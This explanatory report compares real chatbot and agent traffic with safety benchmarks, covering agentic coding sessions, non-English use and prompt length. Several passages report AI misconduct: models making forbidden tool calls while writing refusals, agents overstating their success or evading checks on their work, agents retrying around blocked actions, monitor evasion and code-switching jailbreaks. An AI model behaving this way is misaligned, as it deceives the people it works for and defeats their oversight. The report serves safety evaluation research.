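When WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M began collecting conversations in 2023, a request was a message that someone typed, and the model could only reply with text. By 2026, a growing share of requests went to agents, which can edit files, run programs and search databases. A person gives an agent a short instruction, and the agent calls the model many times without further input. Businesses also use software that sends requests to a model automatically. About two-thirds of the safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed test isolated single turns, which look very little like this work.

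### Anthropic's record of the change

Anthropic has tracked the change since early 2025 in its Economic Index, a series of reports on what customers use Claude for. A model sorts each conversation into one of five types:

- Directive: the user hands over a task, such as translating a document, and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth.
- Feedback loop: Claude does the task and the user responds with short corrections or results.
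- Task iteration: the user and Claude refine a piece of work together.
- Validation: the user asks Claude for feedback on their own work.
- Learning: the user asks for an explanation.

Anthropic counts the first two as automation and the other three as augmentation, but the boundary is blurry. The January 2026 report gives "edit", "rewrite" and "revise" as typical words for task iteration, yet the June report's example of a feedback loop is a request to edit an email and then make it more casual. A classifier could reasonably put that conversation in either group.

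Anthropic (2026) gives these shares for Claude.ai in its January report. The August figures follow from the changes it states.

| Month of the data | Augmentation | Automation | Directive only |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

Anthropic (2025) first reported on business use through its API in September 2025. It found that 77% of this use followed automation patterns, compared with about 50% on Claude.ai. By November 2025, office and administrative tasks such as managing email, processing documents and scheduling had grown to 13% of API records. In March 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that the shares of two other kinds of automated work had at least doubled in three months: sales outreach, such as drafting cold emails, and market trading, such as monitoring positions and proposing investments.

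The March report also describes coding moving from Claude.ai to the API, mostly through Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Between November and February, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of Claude.ai conversations, which Anthropic attributes partly to this move. But the share of Claude.ai conversations about coding and related tasks barely changed, from 34% in November to 35% in February. A rise in personal use from 35% to 42% and a fall in coursework from 19% to 12% may therefore explain more of the drop in the top ten tasks' share.

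API figures are also becoming harder to interpret. Claude Code splits a job into many small API calls, and Anthropic's classifier labels each one as a separate task, so counts of API records partly measure an agent's steps rather than people's requests. The growing number of these calls may be one reason the automation share of API traffic fell sharply in the February data.

In June 2026, Anthropic replaced its week-long samples with continuous sampling and began grouping ordinary chats with Cowork, its agent for office tasks. It still defined automation as directive conversations plus feedback loops, but it calculated a separate share for each of about 9,700 survey respondents from up to 20 of their sessions, including Claude Code sessions, so those shares can't be added to the table above. In mid-November, Anthropic's Economic Index page still listed June 26 as its last update.

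In the June report, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. Anthropic also rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating the same kinds of work more fully, and the rest came from differences in what they asked for.

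### What people ask coding agents to do

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model assigned each session to one kind of work. Writing new code accounted for 25% of sessions, fixing code for 26%, and testing code or directing other agents for 5%. Operating software accounted for another 17%, planning or understanding a system for 14%, and analysing data or writing documents for 13%.

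Fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of sessions over the seven months, while operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, grew from 14% to 21%. This shift matters for safety because a mistake in a live system can affect its users immediately, unlike a mistake in a draft program that no one has run yet.

People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Someone who reads only the prompts in a log will therefore miss most of the choices that could cause harm.

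The study covers only interactive sessions, but a person is least likely to notice a mistake in time during non-interactive ones. Anthropic says non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity and that the company still needs a way to measure it.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to have their work with coding agents logged in public. The most common specific request was to explain existing code or behaviour, at 18.2% of prompts. Writing new code and debugging each made up 12.1%. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code, and all of it comes from early adopters working on public projects, so it is probably a poor guide to how a bank's programmers use agents.

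*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that active users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly users in June, about 20% of them knowledge workers who use it for things like reports and spreadsheets. According to OpenAI data, fewer than 1% of consumers use agentic tools like Codex, compared with 17% of people inside companies. Virtualization Review (2026) notes that the Codex study's strongest evidence comes from OpenAI's own staff, who are far from typical, and that the amount of text an agent produces doesn't measure how much work it completed.

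Other scientific users often analyse data. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports on 207,049 research sessions. Data analysis was the main activity in 33.7% of the Claude sessions and 48.1% of the Claude Code sessions.

Agents can produce more work than people can check. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read all their agents' output.

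### What happens after a short instruction

Suppose a developer types "fix the login bug". A coding agent might handle it like this:

1. The agent sends the model the instruction, along with standing instructions and a list of available tools.
2. The model asks to search the project for files about logging in. The agent runs the search and sends back the results.
3. The model reads several files, including notes by other programmers, and runs the project's tests.
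4. A test fails. The model reads the error message, edits a file and runs the tests again.
5. The tests pass, and the model writes a short summary for the developer.

The developer typed four words, and the rest of the text the model read came from the agent's maker, the project's files, the tools or the model itself. Any of that text can affect what the model does next, and strangers may have written some of it. If an attacker has hidden an instruction in one of the files, the model may follow it even though the developer's request was harmless.

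*Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measures the structure of 13.5 million coding agent sessions on GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. The sessions came from 3.2 million users, all in the United States, during the first week of June 2026. The data doesn't include what anyone wrote, so it can't be used to measure how often agents did harm, but it shows how much a session differs from a test with one question and one reply.

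| | Simple chat test | Median Copilot session | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| User messages | 1 | 3 | 15 |
| Calls to the model | 1 | 15 | about 100 |
| Tool calls | 0 | 13 | about 111 |

The agent itself started 87% of the calls to the model. Claude Code sessions are similar. A typical session has about four user prompts, each followed by an average of about ten actions. Experts' prompts led to about 12 actions each, compared with about five for novices.

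Long sessions create problems that a single question can't reveal. In 7.8% of Copilot sessions, the agent shortened the session's history to make room for more, dropping over 70% of the text it had been sending to the model. An early instruction such as "don't touch the customer database" could get lost this way. Tools failed in 9% of turns, and the agent often tried again by itself. A safety test would need to check that an agent doesn't look for a way around a blocked action.

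The number of actions also affects how one should report a harm rate. Suppose one tool call in 10,000 does something harmful. Copilot averages 7.6 tool calls per turn and 43.6 per session, so the expected number of harmful actions is:

- 10 per 100,000 tool calls;
- 76 per 100,000 turns;
- 436 per 100,000 sessions.

All three describe the same agent. Comparing its rate per turn with a chatbot's would make sense for judging the risk of sending one more message, but not for judging how reliable each action is.

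Grading each action separately can also miss harm. An agent might look up a list of patients and a list of prescriptions, both of which it has permission to see, and combine them to reveal who takes which drug. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M contain no such chains of actions, which is one reason old chat logs are poor predictors of agents' failures.

### Refusing in text but acting anyway

A model can also write a refusal after it has done what the user asked. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested how often this happens by giving six models simulated tools in six areas of work: medicine, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. For each area, they wrote seven scenarios that asked for forbidden data. Five used a jailbreak technique and two were plain requests. Two more scenarios asked for permitted data, to check that the test didn't mistake ordinary work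 for a violation.

The researchers used either neutral standing instructions, instructions to check that each action was authorised, or encouragement to use tools freely. They also varied whether the request named the tool and whether a separate program monitored or blocked forbidden calls. After repeating each combination three times, they had 17,420 usable runs.

A program compared each tool call with fixed rules, so the main result didn't depend on another model's judgment. The table shows how often each model attempted at least one forbidden call in the seven forbidden-data scenarios. The last column shows how often a model attempted such a call but then refused in its final message without revealing personal data, which the researchers call a GAP.

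| Model | Forbidden call, neutral instructions | Forbidden call, safety instructions | Forbidden call, tool use encouraged | GAP, safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 5% | 26% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 27% | 84% | 7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67% | 43% | 76% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 62% | 50% | 7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70% | 36% | 75% | 6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 77% | 40% | 85% | 4% |

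Even with safety instructions, 219 runs, or about 5%, were GAP cases. A grader who read only the final message would have counted all of them as safe. GPT-5.2 had the highest rate when the instructions encouraged tool use. It refused in 266 runs but had attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them, or 79%. The equivalent figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7%.

The rate of forbidden calls is a better measure of danger than the GAP rate, because a model that never refuses has a GAP rate of zero however many forbidden calls it attempts. When tool use was encouraged, DeepSeek V3.2 had a GAP rate of only 1% but attempted forbidden calls in half of its runs.

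Claude's lead over the other models is also hard to interpret. With neutral instructions, it used no tools in 74% of runs. In runs where a tool was used, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11–24% of the time. Claude's lead therefore doesn't show that it is better at telling permitted calls from forbidden ones once it starts work, though using no tools may be the right response to a jailbreak.

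Some GAP cases are less alarming than they sound. The test graded only the message after all the tool calls, so the forbidden call always came before the refusal. A model might have opened a file containing private data and then refused to reveal it. That is better than revealing the data, though Cartagena and Teixeira reasonably count it as a failure because the tool descriptions identified the data as sensitive. A late refusal would not help if the tool deleted records or sent money.

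Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that models choose their words and their tool calls through partly separate processes, and that safety training has mostly shaped the words. This is plausible, but the test doesn't measure what happens inside a model. The processes can't be entirely separate, because written safety instructions reduced forbidden tool calls in all six models, from 69% to 27% for GPT-5.2.

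With neutral instructions, blocking forbidden calls made personal data 6 to 31 percentage points less likely to appear in replies. Blocking had no detectable effect on how often models attempted the calls, although the test could easily have missed a difference of less than about 10 points. Developers who rely on blocking need rules that cover every dangerous action, because the model may keep trying any that the rules leave out.

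The percentages don't estimate how often agents fail in real use. Most of the forbidden-data scenarios were jailbreaks, every session began with a single English request, and the simulated tools returned data without requiring a password. The models also predate the current generation. In the scenarios with permitted data, 3.8% of runs still broke a rule, mostly because DeepSeek requested more than it needed. This is a small but useful sign that agents can also overstep during legitimate work.

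### Tests based on real work

Several tests from 2026 start from real coding sessions. *SWE-Together* (2026) uses sessions that developers donated or published, including some from SWE-chat. Baumann and colleagues say that it turns these sessions into multi-turn tasks in which an agent works with a simulated user, and that another test, SWE-INTERACT, also bases its simulated user on SWE-chat. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) introduces CropChat, also built from SWE-chat, and cites two more tests based on real use, RealClawBench and REAP.

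These tests mainly measure how well agents do software work. They are more realistic than isolated coding problems, but an agent could finish a task and still expose a password or delete someone else's files. A safety test built from the same sessions would also have to grade the steps the agent took to reach the result.

Safety researchers have also begun to use the sessions. SecureForge uses Python tasks from SWE-chat to test ways of preventing security flaws in code that models write. SLEIGHT-Bench tests whether monitoring systems can catch agents that try to evade them, but it uses SWE-chat only for examples of harmless behaviour.

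Baumann and colleagues looked for security flaws in the code that developers kept. They ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known kinds of flaw, on each project before and after every change. Changes introduced 0.47 flaws per 1,000 lines when an agent had written more than 99% of the code, 0.15 when the developer and agent had shared the writing, and 0.12 when the developer had written everything. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and developers may give agents different kinds of code from the kinds they write themselves. Some flaws that Semgrep reports may also be impossible to exploit. Developers rarely ask for insecure code, so a test that counts refusals of harmful requests would miss these flaws.

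Agents also mislead their users. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research group Transluce that found severe cases of agents evading checks on their work in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions and overstating their success in 1.8%. A few heavy users can strongly affect these rates in a collection of this size. Users caught many problems themselves, correcting or interrupting the agent after about half of their prompts, while Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

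Most failures in real sessions seem to be recoverable. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines SWE-chat with a larger set of published chat histories, totaling 20,574 sessions. In 90.5% of the episodes it identified, the failure wasted the developer's effort and reduced their trust but did no irreversible damage. Most of these developers could see the agent's work and undo it, which may not be possible once an automated system has sent an email or placed a trade.

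## Languages other than English

English accounts for about half of the turns in WildChat, but most public safety test sets are entirely in English. A developer that tests only in English has to assume that its model behaves equally well in other languages, and that speakers of those languages ask for the same things.

### Which languages people use

Zhao and colleagues ran a language detector on each turn in several collections of conversations. In WildChat, they found 68 languages with more than 100 user prompts each.

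| Language | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| English | 52.94% | 78.00% |
| Chinese | 13.38% | 2.46% |
| Russian | 11.61% | 2.77% |
| French | 3.42% | 1.52% |
| Spanish | 2.66% | 2.38% |
| German | 1.30% | 1.54% |
| Other | 14.69% | 11.34% |

The last row can include common languages without showing them separately. Zheng and colleagues list Portuguese as the second most common language in LMSYS-Chat-1M by number of conversations, ahead of Russian and Chinese. Neither site's mix of languages is a reliable guide to the mix in a commercial product, because both sites attracted unusual visitors.

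ChatGPT's users are more mixed in language than either site's visitors. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Users Are Now Mostly Non-English*, more than half of active users on consumer plans write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. This figure counts people, not messages. OpenAI assigns each adult user the language they use in the most messages, so someone who writes 40% in English, 30% in Hindi and 30% in Marathi counts as an English user. The share of messages in English could therefore be higher or lower than the share of English users.

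Anthropic reports Claude.ai use by country. In 2025 the United States accounted for 21.6% of use, followed by India, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. India's share was 5.8% that November, according to Anthropic's brief on the country. A user's country is a poor guide to their language. In WildChat, the United States, Britain and Canada together account for about 27% of users' IP addresses, but English accounts for roughly twice that share of turns, so many people elsewhere probably wrote in English.

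### Two languages in one message

Many people mix languages within a message, which linguists call code-switching. One WildChat user asked in Chinese how to write the "introduction" of a paper, writing only that word in English. Another asked in Chinese for a short English dialogue in which a student and a psychologist discuss stress. Zhao and colleagues describe such switching as common but don't count it, and their table can't show it because they label each turn with a single language.

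Few safety tests include messages that mix languages. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 37 benchmarks, 27 of them about safety, and gave 18 of those 27 a zero for coverage of dialects and code-switching. These scores are rough, because when the second author rescored a sample of the benchmarks, the two authors' scores matched only 51% of the time, and agreement on dialects and code-switching was among the lowest.

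Only three of the benchmarks focus on mixed language. Two come from Singapore, where many people speak Singlish, which combines English with Malay, Hokkien and Tamil. The third, CSRT, mixes languages within harmful requests, which raised the success rate of attacks by 46.7% compared with English alone. Mustafa and Wu suggest that safety training may also be weaker for people who mix languages in everyday life. That is plausible, but CSRT's prompts are deliberate attacks, so they don't show how a model treats people who mix languages in ordinary requests.

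### Different languages, different questions

Speakers of different languages also bring different topics. When Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to compare Claude conversations by language, economics, care for ageing populations, and anime and manga came up more often in languages other than English. Elder care was especially prominent in Japanese and Chinese. They measured this with a ratio, here for Japanese:

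**ratio = (Japanese share of a cluster's conversations) / (Japanese share of all conversations)**

A ratio of 3 means that a Japanese conversation is three times as likely as an average one to fall into that cluster. The ratio doesn't show how common the topic is. Several clusters can also describe the same kind of request, and their language mixes might differ.

Other evidence suggests that requests vary by country and language. Anthropic (2025) found that people in Brazil used Claude for translation and language learning about six times as much as the global average. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (Murayama, Miyazaki and colleagues, 2024) examined ChatGPT exchanges that people had posted on Twitter by May 2023. Chinese speakers mostly used ChatGPT in place of a search engine, while Italian speakers more often wanted help with problems or creative work. This evidence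 is older than Clio's, and weaker because people choose what to post.

Researchers know much less about the topics users raise with AI assistants in other languages than in English. Zheng and colleagues grouped only English conversations by topic, and the categories that Zhao and colleagues published for WildChat also cover only English conversations.

### What translation leaves out

Of the 144 open safety datasets that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, 113 (78.5%) are only in English. Ten are only in Chinese, and there is one dataset each solely in Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French. The other 16 combine English with at least one other language. One of those covers 106 languages, but its test cases are machine translations from English.

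Translation takes little work and lets researchers compare answers to the same question across languages, but it can distort the question. Mustafa and Wu report that ChatGPT, when used to translate SafetyBench, refused some unsafe items and altered some unsafe answers. In another project, LinguaSafe, a language model adapted machine translations and people corrected them, which cut the error rate from 71% to 12% for Bengali and from 36% to 3% for Malay.

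Even a perfect translation of a standard English test contains only questions that English speakers thought to ask, so it would miss the local topics that BengaliMoralBench and IndoSafety cover. BengaliMoralBench, which 30 Bengali speakers wrote by hand, has questions about etiquette during planned power cuts and about the difference between zakat, the alms that Islam requires, and voluntary charity. IndoSafety adds seven categories specific to Indonesia, including regional separatism and supernatural beliefs.

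Writing original prompts takes more work than translating existing ones. AfriHate, a collection of hate speech in 15 African languages, required contributions from more than 20 institutions. The writers may also come mostly from one country. In AraSafe, about two-thirds of the Arabic speakers who wrote prompts were from Egypt.

### Is the model worse?

A model can score worse in Swahili than in English because it behaves worse, because the grader makes more mistakes in Swahili, or because the Swahili prompts contain different requests. Giving the model the same prompts in both languages and having people grade the replies largely rules out the last two explanations.

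In the best recent experiment of this kind, AI safety institutes and other public bodies from eight countries and the EU tested two older open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The full English set had 699 prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Translators and native speakers prepared the versions in other languages, some of which covered only part of the set. A language model graded every reply, and people checked its grades.

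On average, human graders accepted 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's. Most other languages scored slightly lower than English, but all were within about 10–15% of it. The models did worst on jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave acceptable replies to only about half of them. On privacy, however, English scored lower than the best other language, by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other.

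These percentages don't measure safety alone, because an acceptable reply also had to be relevant. The results come from a single run with few human graders per language, but they still suggest that much of the gap is real. When a reply passed in one language but its English counterpart failed, or the reverse, the cause was an actual difference in content more than 80% of the time.

The gap can be much larger for a small model. *MultiJail*, a test that Mustafa and Wu describe, translates 315 English prompts into nine languages. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), two models graded Llama 3 8B's answers to this test.

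| Language | Unsafe, graded by GPT-4o | Unsafe, graded by Claude Haiku 4.5 | Invalid, graded by GPT-4o | Invalid, graded by Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Chinese | 24 | 31 | 6 | 1 |
| Korean | 34 | 49 | 13 | 2 |
| Bengali | 39 | 44 | 8 | 3 |
| Italian | 52 | 56 | 6 | 2 |
| Swahili | 129 | 133 | 94 | 71 |

Both graders found about 15 times as many unsafe replies in Swahili as in English, so the choice of grader can't easily explain the difference. The amount of text available for training doesn't explain the whole pattern either, since results were worse in Italian than in Bengali.

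The invalid replies, presumably garbled or irrelevant ones, complicate the comparison. GPT-4o judged 41% of all the Swahili replies unsafe, but 59% of the valid ones. Poor writing may have kept some replies from being harmful, as with the song lyrics that Gaikwad's test asked for in Yoruba. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) warns that tests in poorly supported languages often confuse safety problems with basic grammatical failure. In one of the Telugu tests by Vij and colleagues, a model asked whether a man in Yokohama was someone's father replied with an incoherent biography of a film star.

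### Weak language skills or weak safety training?

*Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compares each of four open models with an altered copy to separate these two possibilities. The copy lacks a direction in the model's internal activity that is associated with refusing. Removing this direction disables much of the safety training but leaves most other abilities intact. If a model writes poor Thai, its altered copy does too, so the weakness largely cancels out in the comparison.

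The researchers used 300 prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, in English and five other languages. A judge, GPT-5-mini, chose the more helpful of each pair of replies. The cost of safety training in language L is

**Cost(L) = P(the altered copy's reply is more helpful, given language L)**

The researchers then subtracted the cost in English. In most cases the other languages had a higher cost. In a separate jailbreak test, many also gained less protection from safety training. Chinese gained almost as much protection as English but still had a higher cost in most of the models. One model, Qwen3, had a low cost in some languages, but mainly because its safety training had little effect in those languages.

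Refusals explained only part of the loss in helpfulness. On two of the three prompt sets, the original models refused barely more often than their altered copies. Their replies were less helpful mainly because they gave less usable detail and were less thorough, which a test that counts refusals would not measure.

The judge's errors may account for some of the difference between languages. A judge that guessed at random would pick the altered copy about half the time. If the judge picks the altered copy less than half the time in English, making more mistakes in Thai would raise that rate, even if safety training did no more damage in Thai than in English.

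### Is the grader worse?

Vij and colleagues found that their automatic grader disagreed with human graders on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. These rates are about as large as the gaps between languages that the test was meant to measure. In the most common kind of disagreement, the automatic grader accepted a reply that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, a user with a lock of a named man's hair asked about running a DNA test on it. The model explained what the sample would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The automatic grader passed this reply and the human grader failed it.

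A model can look safer in the language where it is less safe if the grader misses more of the harmful replies in that language. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives harmful replies to 4% of prompts in English and 6% in Telugu. The grader catches 90% of the harmful replies in English but only 50% in Telugu, and never flags a harmless one. The measured unsafe rates are then 3.6% in English and 3% in Telugu.

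Some automatic filters fail almost completely outside English. In RabakBench, one of the Singapore tests, the open safety classifier WildGuard had an F1 score of 78.89% on Singlish and 2.32% on Tamil. F1 combines the share of harmful texts a classifier finds with the share of the texts it flags that are actually harmful. A developer that used WildGuard to grade Tamil replies would learn almost nothing about their safety.

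Refusals are hard to count too. *AfriGuard* (2026) compared two graders on replies in ten African languages. One found few refusals of unsafe prompts in most of the languages, and the other found more, perhaps partly because it could process longer replies without truncating them. Vij and colleagues note that models tend to avoid blunt refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, so a grader that looks for phrases like "I can't help" would undercount refusals.

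Newer graders may do better. In *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), which tests models that read both images and text, GPT-5 agreed with people on 93.41% of judgments on average across ten languages. But this average can be high even if the grader does badly in one language, so developers need human checks in each language for which they report results.

### Are the requests different?

To measure the effect of the requests alone, a researcher would keep the model, language and grader the same and change only the prompts. IndoSafety comes close to this by varying how formal the Indonesian is. Models that seemed safe when addressed formally gave unsafe replies much more often when addressed in colloquial Indonesian. People chatting on their phones are unlikely to use the formal language of translated tests.

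The Chinese benchmark FLAMES covers values such as harmony and benevolence alongside more standard safety topics. Mustafa and Wu report that its prompts drew unsafe replies from ChatGPT 53% of the time, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% for two simpler Chinese tests. All three tests are in Chinese, so the language can't explain the gap. The FLAMES prompts are also more devious, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from their cultural content.

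### Reweighting an English score

A developer who has a harm rate for each language can average the rates, weighting each by that language's share of real traffic. The example below uses WildChat's language shares and **invented harm rates**.

| Language | Turns per 100,000 | Invented harmful replies per 100,000 turns in that language | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52,940 | 20 | 10.6 |
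| Chinese | 13,380 | 30 | 4.0 |
| Russian | 11,610 | 30 | 3.5 |
| All others | 22,070 | 60 | 13.2 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 31.3 |

A developer that tested only in English would forecast 20 harmful replies per 100,000 turns, when the real figure is 31.3. With the language mix of LMSYS-Chat-1M, the same rates give about 27.

English-only tests can also exaggerate progress. If a new version of the model halves the harm rate in English and changes nothing else, the test shows a 50% improvement, but harmful replies in actual use fall by only 17%, from 31.3 to 26.0.

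The calculation is accurate only if the rates in it are accurate. If the grader finds only half of the harmful replies in the "all others" row, the true rate there is 120 and the total rises to about 45. Reweighting also cannot correct a rate measured with unrealistic translated prompts.

A low overall harm rate can also hide serious danger to a small group. Suppose English has a harm rate of 20 per 100,000 turns, and another language, which makes up 0.5% of all turns, has a rate of 1,000 per 100,000. That language adds only 5 harmful replies per 100,000 turns overall, but each turn in it is 50 times as likely to produce harm as a turn in English.

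## Length, pasted text, code and typing errors

Most safety test prompts are a few tidy sentences that state exactly what the writer wants, but a real user may type three misspelled words or paste in a 20-page contract with "is this ok?" underneath. If these differences change how safely a model answers, a test made of tidy sentences gives the wrong harm rate for much of real traffic.

### The average message and the typical one

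Several teams have measured message length in tokens with Llama 2's tokenizer, so their averages can be compared. Zheng and colleagues give an average for conversations that 143 people wrote for Anthropic's early work on helpfulness and harmlessness, part of which was red-teaming (trying to provoke bad answers). For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations that people had shared by public link from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. They also give an average for a later, larger release of WildChat.

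| Collection | Mean tokens per user message | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's red-team and helpfulness data | 18.9 | not given |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 69.8 | 143 |
| ShareChat | 135.0 | 1,821 |
| WildChat, first release | 295.6 | 1,609 |
| WildChat, later release | 1,993.3 | 8,800 |

WildChat messages are on average about 16 times as long as those in Anthropic's data. Most are shorter than the WildChat average, because a few messages that contain whole documents pull it up. As an invented example, suppose that 975 of 1,000 messages have 40 tokens each and the other 25 have 10,400. The mean is 299 tokens and the standard deviation is about 1,617, both very close to the figures for WildChat's first release, but the median is 40, and the 25 long messages contain 87% of the text. Other mixtures would fit too, but this one shows that WildChat's average is compatible with nearly everyone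 writing a sentence or two.

*ServeGen* (2025), a study of commercial model traffic, found the same lopsided shape, with a long tail of very large inputs, so medians are more informative than means. In *Denoising Surface*'s (2026) sample of LMSYS-Chat-1M, the median prompt had 42 tokens and the mean was 99.8. ShareGPT, another collection of shared chats, had the same median but a mean of 207.7. *PromptPrint* (2026) took 20 WildChat prompts from each of 1,034 users, so that each user counted equally, and found a median of 98 characters, less than two lines of text.

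A typical real message is thus perhaps twice as long as the average prompt in Anthropic's data, but the difference is much larger among the longest messages. A random sample of 520 messages from the invented example would include only about 13 documents, so a developer who wants to know how a model handles long inputs has to select more of them deliberately.

WildChat's near-identical automated prompts also distort the averages. To correct for this, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) groups prompts that share their first 100 characters and keeps at most five from each group. The near-identical prompts may partly explain why the mean is almost seven times as high in the later release.

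Prompt length also depends on the service. According to *Search Arena* (2025), prompts in the full WildChat collection are about ten times as long on average as prompts sent to models with web search, whose users more often want a quick fact.

### What the model reads

A model usually reads much more than the user's latest message. Aubakirova and colleagues found that the average request on OpenRouter grew from about 1,500 input tokens to over 6,000 in roughly two years. Most of the growth came from programming requests, which routinely exceeded 20,000 input tokens. Requests in other categories changed fairly little in length.

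*A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) covers 6.12 billion requests made from April 2025 to April 2026 to a platform that hosts thousands of models. Its totals work out to an average of about 5,850 input tokens and 410 output tokens per request. Inputs ranged from roughly 100 to 100,000 tokens and grew longer over the year, while outputs got shorter.

These figures can't be compared directly with the message lengths above because they include standing instructions, the earlier conversation and, for agents, the output of tools. Much of this text is also repeated. Nixon and colleagues found that, for most requests, the system had already processed either almost none or almost all of the input while handling an earlier request.

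The total length is the relevant measure for a safety test, though, because all of that text can influence the reply. A 19-token prompt sent with no instructions and no history is shorter than almost anything this platform received.

### How many turns

Zhao and colleagues found that about 41% of WildChat conversations had more than one turn and 3.7% had more than ten. Since the average conversation had about 2.5 turns, those with more than ten must contain at least 16% of all turns, and opening messages make up only about 40%. In the other 60% of turns, the model also receives the earlier conversation, a situation that a set of isolated prompts doesn't test.

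Conversations on commercial services look longer. In ShareChat, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) found a mean of 7.5 exchanges per conversation for ChatGPT and 11.2 for Gemini, with a median of 3 for both. Perplexity, an answer engine built around web search, had a mean of 1.6 and a median of 1. People may be more likely to share conversations they put work into, so the figures for all conversations could be lower.

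Role-play is the extreme case for conversation length. In *PIPPA* (2023), a collection of chats with Character.AI characters, the median chat had 10 turns, the mean was 40 and the longest had 11,491.

### What people put in a message

Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied how 7,955 WildChat users phrased their requests. The paper distinguishes the request itself from the context, any role assigned to the model, and the stock phrases that connect the parts of the message. If someone writes "Summarize this:" and pastes an article, the article is context. Users gave the model a role in fewer than 10% of sessions, although role-play is common in jailbreak tests.

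Pasted text is common. Based on the ChatGPT figures for writing requests, users supply a text to work on in roughly one message in six, not counting code and error logs.

Users quickly form habits in how they phrase requests. Zhu and colleagues found that phrasings from a user's first sessions were 5 to 50 times as likely to recur later. If a model tends to misread one of these phrasings, the same person may get bad answers repeatedly, while the overall rate of bad answers in production barely changes.

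Many messages are careless or vague. One WildChat user wrote "make a ceer model paragraph", probably about an essay format, and another wanted help with "buying a car from a junkyard that hasnt ran since 1975". Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that 3% of their WildChat sample consisted of a single greeting. People also seem to take less care when writing to a chatbot than to a person. *Mind the Gap: Linguistic Divergence and Adaptation Strategies* (2025) found that messages to human agents scored 5.3% higher on grammar and 14.5% higher on politeness.

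Users can change topics without warning. One person asked whether it is wrong to feel depressed and in the next message asked for PHP code to split a bill. In *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), 1,058 recruited participants used chatbots for everyday tasks they chose themselves. Completely new requests made up 12.5% of their messages, or about one in six excluding opening messages. The earlier question about depression may still matter when a model answers the one about code, and single-turn tests can't measure how well the model handles this.

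### Requests that come with a document

The clearest evidence that a prompt's form affects safety comes from tests with long documents. For *LongSafety*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had workers search the web for documents on sensitive subjects and write instructions about them that might lead a model to give a harmful answer. This produced 1,543 cases averaging 5,424 words. *LongSafety* tested 16 models with the instruction alone, before the document, and after the document.

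When the document was included, a model passed a case only if both of its replies were safe. This rule lowers scores even if the document has no effect. If a fraction *q* of a model's replies are safe and the two replies are independent, the model passes *q*² of the cases, which is the figure in the last column of the table. The two replies probably agree more often than independent replies would, so the rule alone should lower scores by less than that column shows.

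| Model | Safe, instruction alone | Safe, with document | *q*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.9% | 51.6% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.6% | 19.1% | 58.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2% | 13.4% | 55.1% |
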